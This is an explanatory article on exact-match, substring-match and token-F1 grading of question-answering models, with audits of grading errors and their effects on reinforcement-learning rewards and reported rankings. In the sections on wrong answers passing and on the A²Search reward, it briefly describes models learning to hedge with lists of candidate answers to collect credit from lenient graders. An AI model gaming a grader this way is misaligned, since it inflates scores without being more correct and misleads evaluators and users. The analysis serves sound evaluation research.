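# Exact-match and substring-match grading of question-answering models: effects on training and on reported results

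## What are exact match, substring match and token F1?

Exact match, substring match and token F1 are rules for grading short answers to factual questions by computer. Each one compares the text of an answer with a reference answer, which the makers of a dataset count as correct, and returns a score from 0 to 1. Researchers use these rules to report how many questions a language model gets right, and also to train models to score higher.

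The same answer can score 0 under one rule and 1 under another. Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein*, the reference answer is "Mary Shelley", and a model replies, "The novel was written by Mary Shelley." Exact match requires the reply to be identical to the reference, so it scores 0. Substring match requires only that the reference appear somewhere in the reply, so it scores 1. Substring match gives the better grade here, but it also gives a 1 to "Mary Shelley or Percy Shelley", which few readers would accept as an answer.

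### From copied spans to written sentences

Exact match and token F1 became the usual pair of metrics in 2016. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers had written about Wikipedia articles. Each answer was a span, a run of words copied from the passage, and a system had to pick the right one. A strict comparison makes sense for this task because a system that finds the right place in the text will usually return the right string.

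Even then, exact match was an imperfect fit. Each question in the development and test sets had at least three human answers, so Rajpurkar and colleagues graded the second answer against the others, as if a system had produced it. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches came from optional words ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough"), and few came from disagreement about the answer.

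Later datasets adopted both metrics. *ReCoRD* (2018), a test of commonsense reading comprehension, defines them in almost the same words. People scored 91.31 on exact match there and 91.69 on F1, a gap of less than half a point, compared with nearly ten on SQuAD. How far exact match falls below F1 therefore depends a good deal on the kind of answer a dataset contains. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024) surveys ten short-answer datasets and lists exact match and F1 together as the metrics for six of them.

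A modern language model writes its reply word by word rather than picking a span. The reply is often a full sentence with some reasoning in front of it, and exact match scores it 0 even if it contains the right name. Substring match removes that problem by ignoring the surrounding words. *LoongRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to reason over long documents, loosened exact match for a closely related reason. Answers to general questions take many valid forms, and a strict rule rejects some that are correct. Other names for substring match include cover exact match, CEM and SubEM. For example, *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports SubEM as the native metric of MemoryAgentBench, a test of how well AI agents retain information over long histories.

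### What happens before the comparison

Three pieces of preparation come before any of these rules, and they affect the score about as much as the rule does.

The grading program first has to find the model's final answer. This step, called answer extraction, depends on the model marking that answer in an agreed way. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instructs the model to put its answer between answer tags and leave out detailed explanation. LoongRL and *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) use a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting. *Omni-R1* (2026) looks for the words "Final Answer:" and then strips stock openings such as "Answer is". Good extraction removes much of the need for substring match. If the model puts only "Mary Shelley" between the tags, exact match gives the answer full marks because the surrounding sentence isn't compared. If the model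 omits the tags, there may be nothing to compare, and a correct answer can score 0 under every rule.

The program then normalises both strings by lowercasing them and removing punctuation, articles (a, an, the) and extra spaces, so that "The Beatles." and "beatles" become the same string. Normalisation does not reorder words, so "Shelley, Mary" becomes "shelley mary" and still fails exact match against "mary shelley". Nor does it match different names for the same person, such as "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy". It can also make different words identical, since "U.S." becomes "us", the same string as the pronoun.

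Many datasets store several accepted answers per question to allow for different names for the same thing. The program compares the model's answer with each and keeps the best score. For example, *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample TriviaQA question about the palace where Henry VIII was born, with two reference answers, "Greenwich Palace" and "Palace of Placentia". The program accepts either name, but it would not accept a third correct name that is missing from the list.

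### The rules

Write *a* for the extracted answer, *r* for a reference answer, *R* for the list of references, and N(·) for normalisation.

**Exact match (EM)**

EM = 1 if N(*a*) = N(*r*) for at least one *r* in *R*, otherwise 0

**Substring match**

Sub = 1 if N(*r*) appears inside N(*a*) for at least one *r* in *R*, otherwise 0

**Two-way substring match**

Two-way = 1 if N(*r*) appears inside N(*a*), or N(*a*) appears inside N(*r*), for at least one *r* in *R*, otherwise 0

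The second condition accepts answers that are only part of the reference. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model answers "monsoon trough", one-way substring match gives 0 and the two-way rule gives 1. LoongRL uses the two-way rule on the boxed answer. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) gives one measurement of how often the extra condition matters. On 35,821 questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, 457 answers from the raw Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model counted as correct only because they appeared in the reference. Removing that condition lowered the model's average accuracy from 37.68% to 36.20%.

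**Token F1**

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let *c* be the number of words that the normalised answer and the normalised reference have in common, counting repeats, so that a word occurring twice in one string and once in the other counts once. Precision *P* is the share of the answer's words that match, and recall *Q* is the share of the reference's words that match:

*P* = *c* / (words in answer)

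*Q* = *c* / (words in reference)

F1 = 2*PQ* / (*P* + *Q*)

With a little algebra this reduces to a form that is easier to work with by hand:

F1 = 2*c* / (words in answer + words in reference)

When a question has several reference answers, the program takes the highest F1 among them, and the dataset score is the average over all questions. Word order does not affect F1, so "Shelley, Mary" scores 1 against the reference "Mary Shelley".

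Any answer that passes exact match also passes substring match, and any answer that passes substring match also passes the two-way version. So if extraction and normalisation stay fixed, loosening the rule can raise a model's reported accuracy but can't lower it. Token F1 doesn't fit into this order. A hundred-word reply that contains "Mary Shelley" once passes substring match, but if no other word matches, its F1 is only 4/102, or about 0.04. If the program drops up to thirty articles from the reply before scoring, F1 rises to at most about 0.06.

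### One question, six answers

Here is how the rules treat six possible answers to the *Frankenstein* question, with "Mary Shelley" as the only reference.

| Answer | Correct? | EM | Substring | Two-way | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| The novel was written by Mary Shelley | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
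| Percy Shelley | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mary Shelley or Percy Shelley | No, a hedge | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Shelley | Incomplete | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

The fuller name in the second row fails all three matching rules because the middle name comes between the two words of the reference. Allowing extra words before and after the reference doesn't help here. The answer gets credit only under F1. It has three words, the reference has two, and they share two, so the score is (2 × 2)/(3 + 2) = 4/5.

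In the third and fourth rows, F1 gives the same score to a correct sentence and the name of the wrong person. After normalisation drops "the", the sentence has six words, two of them shared with the reference, so its F1 is 4/8. "Percy Shelley" has two words, one of them shared, so its F1 is 2/4. Any threshold that accepts the sentence therefore also accepts "Percy Shelley". The hedge and the bare surname both score higher than the correct sentence, mainly because they are shorter.

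In the last row, "Shelley" might be short for the right answer, Mary Shelley, or it might refer to her husband, and the two-way rule cannot distinguish between these cases.

### Choices that the name of a metric leaves open

The definitions above can be implemented in different ways, so two papers that both report "substring match" may use code that grades the same answer differently.

A program can look for the reference answer as a sequence of characters or of whole words. If the reference is "Niger" and the model answers "Nigeria", only the character search finds a match.

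Substring match can search either the tagged answer alone or everything the model wrote. Suppose the correct answer is "Mary Shelley", and the model writes in its reasoning that Mary Shelley was married to a poet, but puts "Percy Shelley" between the answer tags. Searching only the tagged answer gives a score of 0, while searching the whole output finds "Mary Shelley" in the reasoning and gives a score of 1.

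Answers with several parts raise another problem. One of the sample questions in Wan and colleagues has the reference "Benin and Madagascar". As a single string, it fails to match "Madagascar and Benin" under exact match and both substring rules, although F1 is 1. If the two countries are separate entries in the reference list, "Benin" alone passes, because a match with any entry usually counts as correct. Grading this question properly takes a rule that requires all the parts. *PUMA* (2026), a Polish benchmark of questions about text and images, specifies its matching rules more fully than most benchmarks do. Its simplest rule requires every listed phrase to appear in the response. Optional settings fix a minimum and a maximum number of matches, and annotators can switch off normalisation for a particular rule.

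SQuAD's F1 counts repeated words, while Wan and colleagues define F1 over sets, so each distinct word counts once. Under their definition, the score for "Mary Shelley or Percy Shelley" rises from 0.57 to 0.67 because the second "Shelley" no longer adds to the answer's length. Their description of normalisation mentions lowercasing and punctuation but not articles. If "the" stays in, the score for the correct sentence in the third row falls from 0.50 to 0.44, below the score for "Percy Shelley".

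An answer's score can depend on whether the grading program deletes commas or replaces them with spaces. Wan and colleagues list "56,000" as a correct answer that received an F1 of 0 against the reference "56000". Deleting the comma would have made the two identical. Replacing it with a space would explain the zero, because "56 000" and "56000" have no word in common.

The word "accuracy" can refer to any of these rules or to something else. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the checking procedures in four related papers, mostly on mathematics, and says that such criteria are often incompatible. One of the four compares normalised strings and, if they differ, uses a model judge (a language model that decides whether two answers agree in meaning). *SearchArt* (2026) likewise applies fixed rules first and uses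 a judge when they are inconclusive. *QwenLong-L1* (2025) runs both exact match and a judge and keeps the higher score.

### How a grade becomes a reward

Researchers can also use an automatic grading rule to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a question, a program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires only questions and reference answers, with no need for people to write out solutions or rate replies, so datasets built for testing can also be used for training.

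A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, including all the reasoning and any searches. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm in this literature, samples several rollouts for the same question and scores each one relative to the others. *LoongRL* uses eight. Suppose that one of the eight ends in "Mary Shelley" and another in "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley". With exact match as the reward, training makes the first more likely and the second less likely, though both are right. The model therefore learns the format of the dataset's answers as well as the facts.

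Most of the experiments in this field concern search agents, language models trained to look things up before they answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues describe the usual loop, in which the model reasons about the question and then either writes a search query or gives a final answer. If it writes a query, a search engine returns the top-ranked documents, the program appends them to the text so far, and the model reasons again. Giving an answer ends the rollout. In Wan and colleagues' version, the model has at most ten turns, and every step earns a reward of zero except the last, where the program grades the answer. A rollout that ends without a properly tagged answer earns nothing.

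A single string comparison therefore determines the grade for a long chain of decisions. The chain is even longer in MemAgent, where the model reads a very long document in pieces, rewrites a short memory after each piece, and answers from that memory at the end. Yu and colleagues check only the final boxed answer and apply the resulting reward to every earlier memory update.

Researchers can also apply substring match to a model's search results. In a first stage of training, Wang, Wei and colleagues reward the model whenever a reference answer appears anywhere in the documents it retrieved. They reward the answer itself only in a second stage.

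Projects don't always use the same grading rule for training and testing. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) does, computing both the training reward and the test score by exact match for HotpotQA and with a model judge for TriviaQA. A difference in accuracy between the two datasets may therefore reflect the grading rules as well as the questions. Wan and colleagues initially trained their agent on F1 but tested it with a model judge, so the training reward and the reported score measured different things.

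### The datasets

The same seven question sets appear throughout this research, often together. Wang, Wei and colleagues train on two of them, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and test on all seven.

Three datasets consist mainly of questions that a single lookup can answer. Natural Questions contains 323,045 questions people asked Google's search engine. According to Srivastava and Memon, the version in common use keeps only those with answers of five tokens (roughly words) or fewer. TriviaQA has 95,956 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. PopQA contains questions about particular people, works and places, such as who wrote the Gemma Doyle Trilogy (Libba Bray).

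The other four are multi-hop, meaning that the answer depends on combining several facts. For HotpotQA, crowd workers looked at several Wikipedia documents at a time and wrote 112,779 questions that required reasoning over all of them. A sample question from 2WikiMultiHopQA asks for a Prussian princess's maternal grandfather, so the model has to find her mother and then her mother's father. One MuSiQue question asks for the capital of the county that contains Hickory Grove Estates, Mississippi, and the model has to find the county before it can find the capital, Starkville. Bamboogle is much smaller and has questions such as which rocket launched the first spacecraft to approach Uranus (the Titan IIIE).

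Nearly all the references are names, dates, places or numbers, which makes string matching workable, but they are not always good. Wan and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google language model, to screen their training questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA for malformed or ambiguous questions and for wrong or incomplete references, and they discarded 62% of the questions. One of their examples of poor data asks where *The Beach* was filmed, and the only reference is "island Koh Phi Phi". The crew also shot scenes in Phuket, Bangkok and Khao Yai National Park, but the answer "Phuket" scores 0 under all four rules.

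## How often do string-matching rules misjudge an answer?

"Phuket" is a correct answer to the question about *The Beach* but scores 0, which makes it a false negative. A false positive is a wrong answer that earns credit. To count either kind of error, people have to grade a sample of answers themselves and compare their grades with the rule's scores. Most such audits find that nearly all the answers that pass a string rule are right, but so are many of the answers that fail.

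### Two audits from 2023

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested twelve systems on 301 random questions from the test set of NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions in which the system is given no passage with the question. Ten of the systems retrieved Wikipedia passages and returned a short answer. The other two were OpenAI's language model InstructGPT, prompted once with the question alone and once with 64 worked examples added.

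Two of the researchers graded the 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had written each one or whether it was a reference answer. They could use a search engine. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, and a third person settled those cases. Human grading raised measured accuracy by 24 points on average, but the increase varied widely, as these six systems show.

| System | Exact match (%) | Human graders (%) | Correct answers that exact match rejected |
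|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6 | 71.4 | 82% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 75.8 | 55% |
| DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 | 22% |
| FiD | 47.8 | 64.8 | 26% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 73.1 | 31% |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 73.1 | 27% |

The last column follows from the other two. Kamalloo and colleagues added every answer the graders approved to the reference list and then scored the systems again, so an answer that had passed exact match kept its credit. This procedure can raise a score but never lower it, so it can't detect false positives.

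In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) measured both errors on a much larger sample, released as the EVOUNA dataset. FiD, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bing Chat answered 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. The researchers used exact match for FiD and substring match for the other systems, whose replies were too long for exact match. A second human grader regraded 500 answers from each question set and agreed with the first at least 95% of the time.

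On Natural Questions, 14.7% of all answers were false negatives and 1.1% were false positives. Since about 72% of the answers were correct, string matching rejected about a fifth of the correct answers and accepted about one in 25 of the wrong ones. It did better on TriviaQA, where it rejected about a tenth of the correct answers from each system.

The two teams also defined a correct answer differently. Kamalloo and colleagues judged whether an answer was true, even if that meant overruling the reference. Wang, Cheng and colleagues graded against the reference even where it contained a factual error, and dropped questions whose answers change over time. Their count of false negatives therefore leaves out some errors that Kamalloo and colleagues included. Even so, substring match rejected 20% to 24% of the correct answers from each of the four chat-style systems on Natural Questions. Extra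 words around the right name can't explain those rejections, because substring match ignores them.

### Audits of newer models

Later audits cover newer models, though few publish error counts as detailed as these. *CLEV* (2025), which tests model judges on free-form answers, found that exact match severely understated accuracy, but that human graders strongly agreed with the matches it did find. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) compared exact match and F1 with model judges on four datasets. The largest gap was 81.9 points, for the open model Mixtral 8x7B's answers to HotpotQA questions. Because a lenient judge could also produce such a gap, the researchers checked one of their judges against human verdicts. They concluded that the gap came from errors in the string metrics.

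Better models still phrase correct answers in ways that a dataset's makers didn't anticipate, and string-matching rules can mark those answers wrong. In *VākQA* (2026), a benchmark of spoken questions in Telugu, exact match and F1 each had a correlation below 0.5 with human scores. Both metrics gave 0 to an answer that was correct and more detailed than the reference. *ListQA* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen 3.5 model on questions whose answers are lists. People labelled 3,313 list items as correct or incorrect, and a model judge agreed with them on 92.8%. A cutoff on ROUGE, which scores text overlap, agreed less often.

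Some evidence is more favorable to string matching. *CUS-QA* (2025) asks questions about local knowledge, and most of its answers are names. Three string-overlap metrics correlated above 0.85 with human judgments of correctness when whole systems were compared on the text questions. Unlike exact match, these metrics give partial credit. Model judges did consistently better than the metrics on individual answers. An average over many questions can still rank systems correctly if the rule's errors affect them all about equally. In reinforcement learning, however, each rollout gets its own grade, so an error on a single answer changes what the model learns from it.

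### Why correct answers fail

Kamalloo and colleagues took the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected and sorted them by cause. The table gives examples of the main causes. Most of the examples are theirs, but the date example comes from Wang, Cheng and colleagues.

| Cause | Two answers, both acceptable to the graders unless marked | Would substring match help? |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller or shorter name | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" / "B. R. Ambedkar" | No |
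| Surrounding sentence | "1995" / "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" | If the reference is "1995" |
| Extra word | "citizens" / "ordinary citizens" | If the reference is "citizens" |
| Date format | "8 September 2010" / "September 8, 2010" | No |
| Rounded quantity | "about 3.99 degrees" / "3.97 degrees" | No |
| Paraphrase | "a virtual reality simulator" / "a virtual reality world" | No |
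| Level of detail | "1960" / "July 4, 1960" | If the reference is "1960" |
| Incomplete reference list | "Peking" / "Jicheng", as earlier names of Beijing | No |
| Ambiguous question | "May 07, 2018" / "February 26, 2018", for the next episode of *iZombie* | No |
| Wrong reference | "K'iche" (wrong) / "Mestizos", as Mexico's largest ethnic group | No |

Of the 493 answers, 50.3% meant the same as the reference but used different words. Another 20.6% answered questions that call for a list or have many possible answers. One such question asked for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, and the graders accepted "the United States Postal Service", which wasn't among the references. Differences in level of detail accounted for 15.0%, and ambiguous questions and wrong references together accounted for about 14%.

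Only 10.1% of the failures were explanatory answers that contained the reference, the case that substring matching handles best. Substring matching would also accept some of the answers with an extra word or more detail. But most of the systems gave short answers, so full sentences would make up a larger share of the failures in a sample of modern chat replies.

Even with substring match, paraphrases and synonyms made up 49% to 72% of the 100 errors sampled from each chat-style system in EVOUNA. For FiD, by contrast, 48 of the 100 sampled errors were answers that contained only part of the reference, such as "Leonardo" for "Leonardo da Vinci". Two-way substring match would accept "Leonardo" but still reject "The Mona Lisa was painted by Leonardo", because neither that sentence nor the reference contains the other.

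One remedy is to add more names to the reference list. *What's in a Name?* (2021) took equivalent answers from a knowledge base, a structured database of facts about people, places and things. For a Natural Questions item about the chief executive of Apple, the only reference was "Timothy Donald Cook", so a model's answer of "Tim Cook" failed exact match until the researchers added the shorter name. They note that TriviaQA already has comprehensive answer lists while Natural Questions doesn't. This probably helps explain why, in EVOUNA, substring match missed about twice as many correct answers on Natural Questions as on TriviaQA. But, as Kamalloo and colleagues point out, a knowledge base is unlikely to contain numbers or common phrases, so it can't supply alternatives for many of the rows in the table.

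Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, count a candidate as correct if it is equivalent to the reference or improves on it, so a more precise answer may replace a vague reference but not the reverse. They collected more than 23,000 human judgments of SQuAD answers and used them to examine token F1. One fault was that its partial scores can be misread as degrees of correctness that aren't there. Another was that the calculation leaves out the question. "1960" and "July 4, 1960" get the same F1 whether the question asks for the year or the day the fiftieth star joined the American flag, but "1960" only answers the question about the year.

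No method of comparing an answer with a reference can help if the reference is wrong. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) reports many such problems in a benchmark with several answers per question. Some of the models' apparent errors were correct answers missing from the reference list, and some listed answers were not fully supported by the evidence. The researchers checked candidate answers by hand against Wikipedia and the web, sorted them into matches, non-matches and debatable cases, and excluded the debatable ones from their metrics. Wan and colleagues discarded faulty questions from their training data for the same reason.

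### Questions with several valid answers

Some questions have two correct answers that refer to different things. One MuSiQue question asks who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The performer, Rodney Crowell, released records on more than one label. The reference answer is Warner Music Group, but Sony Music Entertainment, the parent of Columbia Records, is also defensible. A search agent that finds the Columbia recordings and correctly identifies Sony as the owner gets a reward of 0.

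In *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such questions, then trained a model to give several answers where the evidence supports them. They started with 49,938 training questions from MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Natural Questions, and worked in four steps.

1. Five existing search agents each attempted every question 16 times, which produced about 3.99 million rollouts.
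2. A language model removed answers that meant the same as the reference. If none of an agent's 16 attempts matched the reference, the researchers discarded all of that agent's attempts at the question, on the grounds that it probably couldn't solve it. After removing duplicates, they had 208,829 rollouts.
3. Four commercial language models checked whether the search results in each rollout supported its answer. The researchers kept an answer if at least three of the four called it supported, which left 19,529 rollouts.
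4. One of those four models then grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "five" and "5", and stored the variants as aliases.

Two of the researchers checked 100 accepted answers at each vote threshold in the third step. They agreed with 64% of the answers when one vote was enough, 79% with two votes, 96% with three and 99% with four. Requiring four votes would have halved the number of rollouts, so they chose three.

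At least one alternative answer was found for 19.0% of the questions, including 27.6% for MuSiQue, 19.3% for Natural Questions and 7.2% for 2WikiMultiHopQA. A rougher version of the procedure, run on test questions with fewer attempts, found alternatives for 19.7% of MuSiQue, 14.7% of PopQA, 12.7% of Natural Questions, 11.1% of HotpotQA, 8.6% of 2WikiMultiHopQA, 8.0% of Bamboogle and 7.0% of TriviaQA. These figures depend on what the agents happened to find and on how generously one reads the question. One question asks where an Ottoman sultan died. The reference answer is Constantinople, and the alternative is Çırağan Palace, which is in Constantinople. Some readers would call this a difference in detail rather than an ambiguity.

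Zhang and colleagues score several answers at once by applying F1 to whole answers instead of words. They count a hit for each distinct reference answer that one of the model's answers matches exactly, directly or through an alias.

precision = hits / answers the model gave

recall = hits / valid answers on the list

AnsF1 is the harmonic mean of the two, as in token F1.

Two names for the same reference count as one hit but two answers, so the model gains nothing by repeating itself in other words. A properly formatted rollout with no hits earns 0.1, and a malformed one earns 0. With at least one hit, the reward is

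reward = 1 − 0.4 × (1 − AnsF1)

If the list contains both record companies, a model that names both receives a reward of 1. A model that names only Sony has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its AnsF1 is 2/3 and its reward is about 0.87. The weight of 0.4 is a compromise, since the model almost always gave a single answer at 0.8 and learned to list many at 0.2.

Training on alternative answers helped under both ways of grading. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged an AnsF1 of 48.4% on four multi-hop test sets under exact match, and 62.7% when a model judge decided which answers were hits. The fairest comparison is with a model the researchers trained on the same questions with only the original references, which scored 44.4% and 57.5%. ReSearch-32B, an earlier search agent with more than four times as many parameters, scored 46.2% and 60.7%.

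Some of that gain may come from hedging rather than from recognising ambiguity. If a test question has one reference answer, a model that gives two answers, one of them right, gets an AnsF1 of 2/3. A model with two candidate answers, each with a 40% chance of being right, would therefore average 0.40 by giving one of them and about 0.53 by giving both. The trained model averaged 1.51 answers per question overall and 2.26 on MuSiQue. On AmbigQA, where people had already listed the alternative answers, it scored 48.1% under exact match, against 44.6% for the single-reference model. This is better evidence that some of its extra answers are valid, although hedging could raise that score too.

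The alternative answers also did little to reduce false negatives caused by differences in wording, so these need a separate remedy. Switching from exact match to the judge still raised the new model's score by 14.3 points, compared with 13.1 for the single-reference model.

### Why wrong answers pass

Exact match produces few false positives, because a wrong answer would have to be identical to a reference. That can happen if the reference is wrong or if normalisation makes two different words the same. Substring match can accept a wrong answer in more ways, because it ignores everything in the answer outside the matched string.

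Substring matching can accept an answer that mentions the reference without giving it as the answer. Wang, Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with the question of who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. A reply that Ernest Hemingway and F. Scott Fitzgerald were close friends, but that Hemingway wrote *The Old Man and the Sea*, contains the right name but doesn't answer the question. Substring matching also accepts a negated answer such as "It wasn't F. Scott Fitzgerald", or a hedged list of candidates that includes the right name. A model may learn to produce such lists if training rewards them.

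Short references can match wrong answers by accident. A program that searches for characters finds "no" in "know" and "5" in "1995". Searching for whole words prevents these matches, but it would still accept "New York" when the question is where in England Judi Dench was born and the reference is "York". The most extreme example in EVOUNA's source data is a question about which season of *Gossip Girl* a character dies in, where the reference is a single opening bracket. Normalisation deletes the bracket and leaves an empty string. Most programming languages treat an empty string as part of every other string, so every answer would pass. Wang, Cheng and colleagues removed malformed references like this one before grading.

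*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) audits 65 answers from experiments with Pythia, a family of small open language models. All 65 passed a character-based substring match but failed exact match. Only five were correct answers in a longer sentence. In 31 cases, the matching characters weren't an answer at all, and in the other 29, the reference answer appeared but not as the model's answer. Written rules assigned these labels, and a check of ten cases agreed with them. The researchers switched to whole-word matching, which should remove many of the 31 accidental matches but doesn't remove the 29 passing mentions.

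Outdated facts are a particular problem when substring match is used to grade tests of memory. In *CMI-Mem*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to manage an AI agent's long-term memory and tested it on MemoryAgentBench, which normally uses substring match. Some of its tasks state a fact, correct it later, and then check whether the agent uses the corrected version. Substring match gives credit to an answer that quotes both versions, even though the task is meant to catch agents that haven't discarded the old fact. For example, in a conversation from another of their test sets, a user first believed that gold status at Starbucks took 125 stars and later corrected the number to 120. The answer "You need 125 or 120 stars" would pass substring match. Wang, Zhao and colleagues replaced the rule with a model judge on most tasks, but they don't report how many answers had passed this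 way.

### Why the error rates depend on answer length

Any extra word makes an answer fail exact match, so the false-negative rate rises steeply once a model writes sentences. Kamalloo and colleagues tested InstructGPT with and without 64 examples of short answers in the prompt. Adding the examples raised its exact-match score by 21.3 points but its accuracy according to human graders by only 4.4, so most of the exact-match gain came from the form of the answers.

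With substring match, a longer answer mainly raises the risk of a false positive, because each additional word is another chance to match the reference. As a rough model, suppose each word in a wrong answer has a one in 1,000 chance of completing an accidental match. The chance of at least one match in *n* words is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 0.5% for a five-word answer and about 5% for a fifty-word one.

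EVOUNA's results for Natural Questions only partly follow this pattern. The rates below come from the human scores and the precision and recall that Wang, Cheng and colleagues report. Precision is the share of passing answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that passed.

| System | Average answer length (tokens) | Rule | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
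|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 4.8 | Exact match | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | Substring match | 23% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 39.9 | Substring match | 22% | 1% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 41.9 | Substring match | 24% | 9% |
| Bing Chat | 49.7 | Substring match | 20% | 8% |

The two systems with the longest answers had the most false positives, but GPT-4 had far fewer than ChatGPT-3.5 even though its answers were almost as long. The number of false positives depends on what the extra words say as well as how many there are. A wrong answer that gives background on one person is less likely to contain the reference answer than one that discusses several candidates.

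Telling models to give short, exact answers can keep both error rates low. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025), which studies attacks on models' recall of facts, did this and graded the answers by substring match. The researchers checked 200 randomly chosen verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. The wrong answers usually named a completely different person or place, and the correct ones didn't use aliases. Zero errors in 200 is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, but even that is far lower than the rates in EVOUNA.

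A model's accuracy also affects how much these errors distort its score. Suppose a rule rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 4% of wrong ones, roughly the pooled rates for Natural Questions in EVOUNA. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 72.4%. A model that is right 5% of the time would score 7.8%, and nearly half of its credit would come from wrong answers.

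## How far do scores and rankings move when only the rule changes?

Grading the same answers with several rules separates the effect of the rule from the model's ability. In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to search Wikipedia while they reason. The table gives four scores, in percent, for the model built on Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Dataset | Exact match | Substring match | Token F1 | Model judge | Highest minus lowest |
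|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 58.0 | 65.4 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 17.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 55.4 | 63.6 | 63.7 | 65.0 | 9.6 |
| Bamboogle | 45.6 | 52.8 | 57.7 | 54.4 | 12.1 |

On HotpotQA, the model scores 58.0% by exact match and 75% by the judge. A rival that scored 65% by the judge would seem seven points better if someone compared that score with the model's exact-match score, but it would be ten points worse on judge scores alone.

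Exact match gives the lowest score on every dataset. The judge gives the highest score on two of them, and F1 gives the highest on Bamboogle. Answers the judge accepted can contribute at most 54.4 points to the F1 score of 57.7 there, so at least 3.3 points must be partial credit for answers the judge rejected.

The spread would probably be wider for a model that gives longer answers. Song and colleagues allowed only a short final answer between the tags and trained with F1 as the reward, which falls with each unnecessary word.

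The paper's other model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, scores about the same as the Qwen model. On HotpotQA it leads by exact match, 58.4 to 58.0, but trails under the other three rules. These gaps are all under 1.5 points, so chance could explain the change of order. Chance can't explain the result for one of the older methods in the same paper.

### The IRCoT reversal

IRCoT alternates between searching and writing out reasoning steps. Song and colleagues list it among 13 methods that use OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to produce the answers. The simplest is plain generation, in which the model answers without searching. The scores are again percentages.

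| Dataset | IRCoT, substring | Plain generation, substring | IRCoT, judge | Plain generation, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 43.4 | 32.4 | 30.8 | 40.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.2 | 34.8 | 11.4 | 34.6 |
| Bamboogle | 27.2 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 28.0 |
| MuSiQue | 19.2 | 13.4 | 21.4 | 17.0 |

IRCoT beats plain generation on all four datasets when graded by substring match, but only on MuSiQue when graded by the judge. Among the 13 methods, switching from substring match to the judge moves IRCoT from second place to last place on HotpotQA and from third place to last place on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

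These figures match, to three decimal places, those published earlier in *ReARTeR* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its 2WikiMultiHopQA test set has 500 questions, so 246 of IRCoT's answers contained the reference answer and the judge accepted 57. At least 189 answers must therefore have passed substring match but failed the judge.

Many of those responses may contain the reference answer without giving it as the final answer. Sun and colleagues didn't use exact match because they found that systems built for reasoning tend to surround their answers with a lot of extra information. Marco-o1, which was trained to reason at length, shows a similar drop on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 44.2% by substring match to 18.4% by the judge.

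The type of question may also matter. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) sorts 1,000 questions from each of three datasets by type. Comparisons, such as which of two films came out first, make up 48% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA sample and 19% of the HotpotQA sample, and the MuSiQue sample has no such category. A question like this names both candidates, so a reply that only restates it contains the reference and passes substring match. If the reference is "no", even "There is no information about either director" passes. When the judge replaces substring match, IRCoT loses 37.8 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 12.6 on HotpotQA, and gains 2.2 on MuSiQue, the order one would expect from the share of comparisons.

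GraphRAG, which organises documents into a network of linked facts, shows the same pattern. *A-RAG* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it with GPT-4o-mini. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it scored 47.2% by substring match but 18.4% by the judge, while on HotpotQA the two scores were almost equal, at 33.3% and 33.2%. The IRCoT and GraphRAG results are not broken down by question type, so the role of comparison questions remains a conjecture.

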